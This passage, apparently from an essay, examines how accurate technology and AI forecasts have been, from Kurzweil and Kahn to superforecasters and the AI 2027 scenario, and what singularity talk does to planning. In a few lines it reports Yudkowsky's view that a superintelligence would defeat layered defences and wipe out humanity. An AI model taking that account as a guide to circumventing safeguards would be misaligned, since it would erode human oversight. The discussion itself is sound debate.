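Kurzweil has the longest public record of anyone in this debate. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 forecasts for 2009 from his late-1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 percent he counted as correct. He used "essentially correct" for events that were only a few years away, which he thought fair because he had made forecasts for decades and not for particular years.

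He also interpreted his own predictions generously. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore music players on their sleeves. He defended his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by pointing to the stacked chips in image sensors.

For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong had nine volunteers judge 172 statements from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42 percent as true or weakly true. A second group, working through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave lower ratings. Armstrong later had 34 assessors judge 105 of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the percentages.

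| Who graded | Year forecast | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

By Kurzweil's count, the rest were partially correct or impossible to decide. Forecasters who grade their own forecasts seem to arrive at similar figures. *More on technological forecasting accuracy* describes another futurist's review of forecasts from the 1990s, which rated 66 percent correct and 22 percent essentially correct.

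None of these percentages measures skill directly. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told assessors to judge only whether a statement was true, however trivial, so "People will breathe oxygen" would have counted as a success. Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was much better than chance, because many of the forecasts were quite specific. But nobody knows what share a well-informed person without Kurzweil's theory would have got right. Many of the forecasts also depend on one another. If a cheap virtual-reality headset fails to appear, for example, every forecast about what people will do with it fails too.

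Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 were most accurate where he expected an existing problem to continue, and least accurate where he expected people to adopt something new. All the assessors agreed on five statements, and they marked all five false. These were about convincing three-dimensional phone calls, artificial touch, and what people would use them for. The statement the assessors rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue, followed by the statement that privacy would still be a major political issue although people had strong encryption.

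His own theory partly anticipates this. He claims that the price and capacity of information technology follow predictable curves, but that nobody can predict which company or technical standard will win. Many of his failures lie between the two, where he inferred from cheap computing what people would do with it. He also expected most meetings and most contact between teachers and students to be remote by 2019, which was false that year but became true a year later because of a pandemic.

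Among the statements in the two sets that the assessors felt able to decide, about 48 percent of those made ten years ahead were true or nearly true, against 26 percent of those made twenty years ahead. The share fell by nearly half over the extra decade, as in the simple model of uniform fog. But two points can't establish a curve, and Kurzweil made bolder claims about 2019 than about 2009. Some of his forecasts may also be late rather than wrong. If technology takes twice as long as he expected, many of his forecasts for 2019 should be true in 2039.

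### Distance and novelty

Older and broader records suggest that a forecast's subject can matter as much as how far ahead it reaches. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted 100 innovations for the year 2000. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, describes a study by Richard Albright in which eight experts rated these forecasts. They judged fewer than half to be good and timely, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communications. All 100 forecasts covered the same span of time, but those two fields had steady trends that a forecaster could extend.

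Studies of forecast accuracy depend on forecasts that somebody can still check. The consultancy Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts from 17 documents, most of them covering ten or more years ahead. It found 761 specific enough to assess, but validated only 435 and used 423 in its statistics. If the excluded forecasts were vaguer or stranger than the rest, published accuracy rates are too high.

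When a forecaster extends a trend, a small error in the slope grows with distance. Gregory Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, reminded the Extropians list that Moore's law had originally put the doubling time for components on a chip at twelve months, not the eighteen months quoted by the 1990s. Over three years, a twelve-month doubling time gives eight times as many components, and an eighteen-month one gives four times as many. Over thirty years, the shorter doubling time gives about a thousand times as many components as the longer one. Both forecasts get the general trend right, and the gap between them widens smoothly, with no date at which prediction suddenly fails.

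New developments cause forecasters more trouble than misjudging how fast existing trends will move. In *Grading my 2018 predictions for 2023* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that predicting five years ahead "feels fifty times harder" than predicting one year ahead, rather than five times harder. He explained that few new trends can surface within a year, so a one-year forecaster mostly has to guess how existing ones will turn out. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the difficulty of a forecast depends on how much can emerge in the period as well as on its length.

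In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks listed dated predictions, which he has scored publicly each year. He predicted that AI researchers would agree on a next big thing beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it, but he did not say what it would be. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, using a kind of neural network called a transformer, which dates from a 2017 paper. Brooks was nearly right about the timing, though transformers are themselves a form of deep learning.

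### Experts and superforecasters on AI

AI researchers have often misjudged their own field. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 of them in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. The median researcher expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then. The median researcher also expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a very hard American mathematics competition, in about 2050. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best student got 90.

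So the researchers had the order wrong as well as the dates. Adjusting one number could have corrected their forecasts if everything had arrived ten years late or taken twice as long as they expected, but it can't correct the order.

Professional forecasters have also been wrong on some questions. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022 and about 52 percent by 2025. A Google model reached 50 percent in June 2022, close to the score they had expected for 2025.

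In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and later compared their forecasts with what had happened. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6 percent.

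On the Olympiad question, guessing at even odds would have lost one bit under the logarithmic score, while the experts lost about 3.5 bits and the superforecasters about 5.4. Both groups' forecast reach on this question was therefore less than three years. Four surprises of this kind count for less than four independent errors, because they all came from one mistake about how fast language models would improve.

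Forecasters also sometimes expect too much. The same people were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen, as Kurzweil was about virtual reality. Errors in both directions are harder to correct for than a consistent bias.

### AI 2027

In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues tell the story of AI month by month until the end of 2027, by which time a fictional American company has built a superintelligence. Unusually, they said beforehand where they expected their foresight to weaken, writing that their forecast through 2026 was much better grounded than the rest.

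They gave two reasons. The first was that later years are harder to predict. The second was that up to 2026 they could mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, but from 2027 AI systems would speed up AI research, with compounding effects that nobody had measured. This puts them between Hanson and Vinge. They expected prediction to become much harder at a particular event, well before superintelligence, but they kept forecasting beyond it.

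In early 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that measurable quantities had moved at very roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on a test of fixing bugs in real software, and the best model scored about 75 percent. Most of their qualitative claims were on schedule. If the whole scenario ran at 65 percent of its pace, the events it places at the end of 2027 would come in mid-2029, still inside Vinge's window.

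Some claims were harder to grade. The scenario follows one company that is ahead of the others. A reader objected that no company was clearly in the lead any more, because each had concentrated on different things, and asked how anyone could score a forecast about the size of the lead. The same reader had taken the scenario to imply that companies would keep their best models to themselves for months, but in practice the gap between internal and public models had been very small. Kurzweil had also thought such details about rivals unpredictable.

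The forecast's warning about 2027 cannot be tested yet. A slower pace in 2025 is little evidence for or against it, because 2025 fell in the period when existing trends were expected to hold.

### Smooth totals and sudden milestones

Broad measures of AI have been easier to predict than individual achievements. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, its Capabilities Index, on which the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. Extending that line would have given good forecasts until November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. That was ahead of the trend and five points above the previous record, a gain that would have taken about four months at the old pace.

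Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, followed a very different pattern. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one. The 30-point gap shows a problem with forecasting milestones, since a forecast that AI would solve the test that month could be judged right or wrong depending on the set-up.

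Averages over many tests are easier to forecast than single tests, partly for mathematical reasons. Scores on a single test often follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, staying near zero for a long time, climbing quickly and then flattening near 100 percent. Two models of very different ability can both score under 1 percent, so a score near zero gives a forecaster almost no idea how far away success is. An average over many tests of different difficulty rises more steadily because some of the tests are in the steep part of their curves at any time. Forecast errors also partly cancel. If forecasts for 100 tests had independent errors of about a year each, the error in their average would be about five weeks.

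When all progress speeds up at once, the errors aren't independent, so the average is wrong as well. The November result may be an early case of this, though one jump of a few months' progress is too little evidence to tell. The index also doesn't measure which jobs the models can do, which is what people most want to know, so even a forecaster who knew next year's score exactly would still have to guess.

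Forecasts about jobs put the largest changes much further away. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey on when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Because of that assumption, someone who answers 2050 but sees only a 70 percent chance of it happening by 2100 is giving a 35 percent chance that it happens by 2050. The question also covers every such occupation, so slow progress in just one could delay the date by decades.

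The two medians are close, but medians hide disagreement between individuals, and AI specialists elsewhere have disagreed widely. *AI 2027* predicted a much greater change about twenty years sooner. The same respondents can also give very different answers to closely related questions. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 2047. When asked the same about machines fully automating every occupation, the researchers gave 2116, although a machine that met the first description would also meet the second. The answer to the first question had moved 13 years closer since the previous year, when it was 2060.

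The institute's respondents gave their answers in April and May 2026, a few weeks after models had scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 and half a year before one solved it. Their forecast may still be right, because solving puzzles is very different from doing every office job. But experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI between 2022 and 2025, which is a reason to give more weight to dates earlier than the medians.

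### Why the record cannot reach the boundary

Most of this evidence fits Hanson's picture better than a sudden limit on prediction. Kurzweil's forecasts got worse with distance, researchers predicted new abilities less accurately than familiar trends, and nobody's knowledge dropped to nothing on a particular date. But all these forecasts were about a world in which people still did most of the research, so they don't show whether prediction would fail suddenly once AI did most of it.

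Vinge also expected prediction to get gradually worse before the singularity, and forecasters in Yudkowsky's four-year model would see only a gradual decline. The record therefore counts against the claim that forecasting works well right up to the singularity, but neither Vinge nor Hanson made that claim.

The closest thing to a test of forecasts beyond human level comes from single tasks in which machines have already surpassed people. Chess programs' ratings, for example, stayed close to their earlier trend after the programs overtook the best human players. But chess programs did not design their successors or change the world outside chess.

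*Improving judgments of existential risk* warns that forecasters may need decades to settle the questions that matter most for policy, and by then "we may have dallied too long". It recommends asking a mixture of questions, some that resolve soon but may not be very relevant, and others that are clearly relevant but hard to settle. For this dispute, the useful short-range questions are about AI research itself. Forecasters could record now what they expect AI systems to contribute to it in 2027 and 2028, then compare the size of their errors with those of 2025 and 2026. If the errors grow much faster once machines do most of the work, *AI 2027* will have been right about when prediction becomes much harder, though this would still happen before anyone had built a superintelligence.

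## What calling the future unknowable did to inquiry and planning

By the late 1990s several Extropians thought that calling the future unknowable was doing harm, whether or not it was true. Bostrom reported in September 1997 that Eric Drexler had used an after-dinner speech at Extro3, an Extropian conference, to warn against defining the singularity by the failure of prediction. Bostrom shared the worry and wrote in his 1998 comment on Vinge that the definition tended to create "a mental block".

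### The charge and the reply

Sandberg complained that many discussions ended when somebody said that nothing can be predicted about the world after the singularity, much as a believer might end one by saying "It is the Will of God". He was criticising the version of the singularity he called the Transcension, in which people turn into something completely unknowable. He thought it the most dangerous of the three versions he described because people saw it as destiny and felt helpless.

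Hanson complained to Vinge that the word "unknowable" had kept many clever people from thinking seriously beyond a certain point, and that many of Vinge's fans regularly scolded others for trying. Vinge himself liked to imagine what lay beyond that point, so Hanson asked him to rebuke the fans.

In his reply, Vinge said that speculating about superhumans was fun and, with a soft takeoff, "a matter of life and death". A soft takeoff would give people years to use what they had worked out.

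Hanson gave no examples of the scolding. The closest case on record is his own argument that July with Clemmensen and Leitl, whom he understood to be saying that nobody could know anything about the subject and so nobody should try. But both went on arguing, and Clemmensen listed seven possible motives for a superintelligence. People who had stopped thinking about the subject would have left no messages, though, so the archive can't show how many there were.

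Nielsen found a similar resignation in a different argument. Some people reasoned that a superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, so making predictions was pointless. He called this the Defeatist Hypothesis and replied that people still have much to learn about what physics allows.

Leitl thought confident forecasting was the more dangerous habit. He warned Hanson that it offers "a mirage" of control, and preferred to plan for a shrinking window of predictability. Suppose a town can build a large power station that costs 100 million and earns 5 million a year for forty years, or a small one that costs 40 million and earns 5 million a year for ten. If the town trusts a forty-year forecast of demand, it can expect a profit of 100 million from the large station and 10 million from the small one. If it can count on only ten years, the large station would lose 50 million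 and the small one would still make 10 million.

Under Leitl's policy, a town that builds the small station gives up 90 million if the next forty years turn out to be ordinary. The policy also needs a forecast, since somebody has to estimate how long the window is and how quickly it is shrinking. Leitl admitted he feared it would not do him much good either. But forecasters' confident errors about AI, in both directions, support his warning about the mirage.

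### Whether anyone could steer

Bostrom's second objection was that Unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that people cannot gain knowledge of the world after the singularity, however hard they try. Anyone convinced of this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not anticipate how their actions would affect the world after it.

In decision theory, the reason to prefer action A to action B is the sum Σ [P(o|A) − P(o|B)] U(o), where U(o) is the value of outcome o. If nobody can foresee anything about the effects of either action, the two probabilities are equal for every outcome and the sum is zero, however much the person cares about the outcomes. But a small difference in the probabilities is enough to give a reason. If A raises the chance that eight billion people survive from 50 to 51 percent, it saves 80 million lives on average.

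This shows that nobody can consistently hold the strict event horizon thesis and also recommend actions for the sake of what comes after the singularity. The thesis could still be true, since steering might be hopeless. Clemmensen came close to this inconsistency in the message Bostrom was answering. He defined the singularity by the failure of prediction, yet urged people to bring it about before anybody learned to design destructive nanotechnology, which he called "evil goo". He could have defended this as preferring an unknown to a known disaster. But if all physically possible futures were equally likely, as he later suggested, hardly any of them would contain people, so the unknown would be little safer.

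Few people who doubt long-range forecasts are completely ignorant about the future. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when they cannot agree on how events will unfold or how probable each outcome is. Bostrom's argument gives them no reason to stop trying to influence the future. Someone who has no idea whether humanity's chance of survival is 10 percent or 90 percent may still have good reason to think that testing an AI system before releasing it would raise that chance.

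Deep uncertainty hinders planning more when people can't tell which direction is better. Building AI sooner might prevent some disasters and cause others, and someone who can't weigh the two has no grounds for preferring a faster or slower pace. Even then, it makes sense to look for actions that would help either way and to keep studying the question. If steering turns out to be impossible, people will have lost little by trying.

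### Religious readings

Some of the strongest comparisons with religion came from people who took the singularity seriously. Brin placed it in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state of being through knowledge and skill. Earlier believers, he said, had put their faith in Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies, often with some contempt for the society around them. Brin said he too believed a singularity was highly likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". His fear that weapons of mass destruction would spread faster than wisdom is a reason to hope for a singularity, but only a weak reason to expect one.

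Max More thought the idea combined technological excitement with Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes. He concluded that such an attractive idea needed critical examination, and argued that institutions and economies would slow any superintelligence down. The strength of those arguments does not depend on the religious parallel.

Vinge accepted some of this about himself. He told Brin that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would meet "some kind of inner needs", and that thinkers who deny any bias are deceiving themselves. He also noticed that Yudkowsky's comment presented the singularity as both good and nearly inevitable, which many successful ideologies have claimed about their own visions, whether or not the claims were true. He added that both claims are sometimes true, and that people would have to watch what happened.

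The scholar of religion Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, linked the impenetrable event horizon to the American idea of the frontier, and the signs supposed to precede the singularity to those in the Book of Revelation. He also reported the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's comparison of Kurzweil with Anselm of Canterbury. Kurzweil wrote that the singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly, and Anselm wrote in the eleventh century that the light in which God dwells was too bright for the eye of his soul.

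Anselm's light resembles Vinge's wall, but Revelation, as Krüger noted, describes the New Jerusalem in great detail. In that respect, Bostrom's track hypothesis, which predicts the world's final state, is closer to Christian prophecy than the event horizon thesis is. Both sides have religious parallels, so the parallels can't show which side is right. Krüger wrote that he was not assessing whether a singularity was technically feasible.

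Evidence about forecasters' motives is more useful for judging their dates than for judging their claims about whether people can predict superhuman minds. A person who wants to live for ever could still be right about the second. Krüger described a 1993 talk by the MIT professor Pattie Maes, who found that almost all the futurists she looked at expected technology to deliver immortality at about the time they would turn 70. That is a good reason to distrust their timing. Armstrong and Sotala later looked for a similar pattern in forecasts of AI and did not find one.

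The political scientist Henry Farrell, in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, wrote about what people do when they face something they can't understand. He quoted a 1975 essay by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, who had gone with his colleague Larry Niven to hear Hawking lecture on black holes. They came away believing that anything might emerge from a singularity, and Niven said he could imagine people who lived near one praying to it.

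Farrell saw two responses to AI today. One is to treat it as a reasoning being with comprehensible goals, in the old hope that people can understand whatever people have made. The other, which he traced to the philosopher Nick Land, is to celebrate technology and capitalism as forces beyond human understanding and let them run. Farrell thought Land's ideas had given rise to effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Land uses the claim that nobody can understand the future as an argument against steering it. Farrell considered both responses misleading. He wrote that people do not fully understand markets or bureaucracies either, but still moderate them and set one against another.

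### Past the event horizon

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, began his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) by writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He then made several forecasts, which should have been impossible under the event horizon thesis. He expected AI systems to produce novel insights in 2026 and robots to do tasks in the real world in 2027, and he thought that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He wrote that most of the path ahead was "now lit", though he found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035. Altman used Vinge's term, but his forecasts fit Hanson's fog, in which prediction fails gradually. His forecast for 2026 was a good one, since AI systems proved several major theorems that year.

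Altman used "event horizon" for a point of no return, which is closer to the physics than the event horizon thesis is. Bostrom used the image the same way in 2026. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him as saying that someone falling into a black hole would "glide over" the horizon and be cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, while everything seemed the same as before. In 1997, Bostrom had wanted to reserve the word "horizon" for the limit of prediction.

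*Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) gave Altman's horizon a third meaning, the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, noted that if the singularity is defined by self-improvement, people can in principle check whether it is happening. That is harder for a limit on foresight, which differs from one observer to another. By this test the horizon had not quite been reached, since Altman described only a "larval version" of self-improvement and said it was different from an AI system rewriting its own code with complete autonomy.

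Other AI leaders made similar statements in 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity. Elon Musk said in January and again in July that it had arrived, and Altman said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Google co-founder Sergey Brin thought humanity was approaching it, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March that human-level AI had effectively arrived, but later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) concluded that the people building frontier AI increasingly believe they have passed its event horizon. But Hassabis's phrase suggests that the singularity is still ahead, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential".

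Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted the gradual change Altman describes with a sudden break after which nobody could predict technology, and attributed the idea of such a break to Kurzweil. That idea fits Vinge much better, because Kurzweil had agreed with Kelly that the singularity is not a discrete event.

Some commentators still use the older meaning. Miessler, in *What the Singularity Actually Means*, defined the singularity as the moment when people can no longer see what is coming. He thought people could forecast a world with AI as good as human experts, because it would be like adding a billion professionals, whose work is already familiar. He expected forecasting to fail only when AI surpassed every human expert. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, considered several definitions, including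 the loss of foresight, and found that none yet applied. He also complained that Altman and Musk had not said which one they meant.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, combined the old meaning with the new one in "Inside the Event Horizon", a lecture he gave to economists and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in October 2026 (Clark, 2026, published in *Import AI 477*). He quoted Vinge's line about a point where people must discard their models and said that the singularity had begun. He then told his audience to expect faster progress throughout science, great wealth and potentially great danger. His forecast contradicts the strict thesis but fits Vinge's milder one, since Clark predicted the general direction of events and also that they would be confusing.

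The newer meaning can also discourage people from trying to steer events. Someone who believes that humanity has passed a point of no return may conclude that it is too late to choose. Altman did not draw this conclusion, and proposed first solving the alignment problem and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Marcus denied that there was any such point, arguing that people could still switch the systems off if they wanted to. Shivam reported that in the same fortnight as Altman's podcast remark, more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare tools for slowing frontier AI. Their request would make little sense if they thought events were already beyond human control.

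### The Extropians meet again

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, all veterans of the Extropians list, met online to debate the future of AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who openly sides with the transhumanists, compares the meeting to a revival festival, with the same people discussing the same issues as in the late 1990s.

In 1998 Yudkowsky had answered questions about life after the singularity with "Mu", but he now made the most definite forecast of the four, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die. He argued from ignorance to this confident conclusion, saying that nobody can inspect a large language model well enough to know why it does what it does, and that a machine need not hate people to use their atoms for something else. He therefore proposed a treaty under which the United States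 and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would count this policy as a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war. The organisers objected that arguments like his treat speculation as prediction.

More's concern was the harm delay would cause. He said that everyone alive is ageing and will die, and that advanced AI might prevent that. The event's announcement, *AI and Human Change*, describes his position as progress guided by informed risk-taking. His view also depends on a forecast that AI would speed up medicine enough to justify the danger.

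Sandberg took a middle position, which Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) summarises as the view that the risks are real but layers of imperfect defences might be enough. If each of four defences stops 90 percent of accidents and they fail independently, only one accident in 10,000 gets through. If they all fail in the same circumstances, one in ten gets through. Planners who use layers don't have to foresee which accident will happen, but they need some idea of whether the defences share a weakness, and Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would find one.

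None of the four positions in these accounts depends on the claim that nobody can know what comes next. The Mindplex writer defended a modest version of that claim, arguing that people are also black boxes to one another. Even a good mental model of a friend will sometimes be wrong, and he was willing to accept the same unpredictability from machines.

### Planning with a short view

In his 1998 replies, Vinge planned by comparing scenarios, which could contradict one another, and looking for early signs that would tell them apart. Mitchell Porter, another of Hanson's commenters, had suggested a way to generate them. He would turn every disputed assumption into a question and make each question one axis of a matrix, so that each cell was one combination of answers. An empty cell would be a future that nobody had thought about. The matrix quickly becomes unwieldy, since ten yes-or-no questions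 give 1,024 cells. Vinge liked the idea but noted the power of concentrating on three or four scenarios.

Vinge listed some signs that a singularity was developing. The most effective research organisations would stop running short of scientists and engineers, and unemployment caused by technology would persist instead of being offset by jobs in new sectors. The evidence in 2026 is mixed. Clark said that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. But Marcus cited a Wall Street Journal report that large employers, after holding back on hiring, were again planning modest increases in staff.

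The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse took another approach in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), arguing that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years and force people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. The causes they listed included new weapons of mass destruction, dictators who rely on AI, races to claim resources in space, and digital minds that might deserve moral consideration. At ten times the normal speed, the three years between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima would shrink to less than four months.

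This kind of planning requires less foresight than Bostrom's track hypothesis, because planners try to anticipate which decisions people will face, not how the world will end up. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that people can't always leave these decisions to future superintelligent advisers, even if the advisers would understand them better. Some decisions may arrive before trustworthy advisers do, and others may already have settled who controls the advisers by the time they arrive. Their list might still leave out the decision that matters most, but a government that has practised making decisions quickly would be better prepared for that one too.

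There is much less agreement on what a good world after such a period would look like. In July 2025 the computer scientist David Duvenaud and colleagues held a workshop on that question, where researchers and policy experts discussed possible futures after human-level AI. Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute, in *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there". He hoped the workshop would make more people realise this, but worried it would give the impression that experts were calmly handling the situation, much the same false impression Leitl had warned Hanson about.
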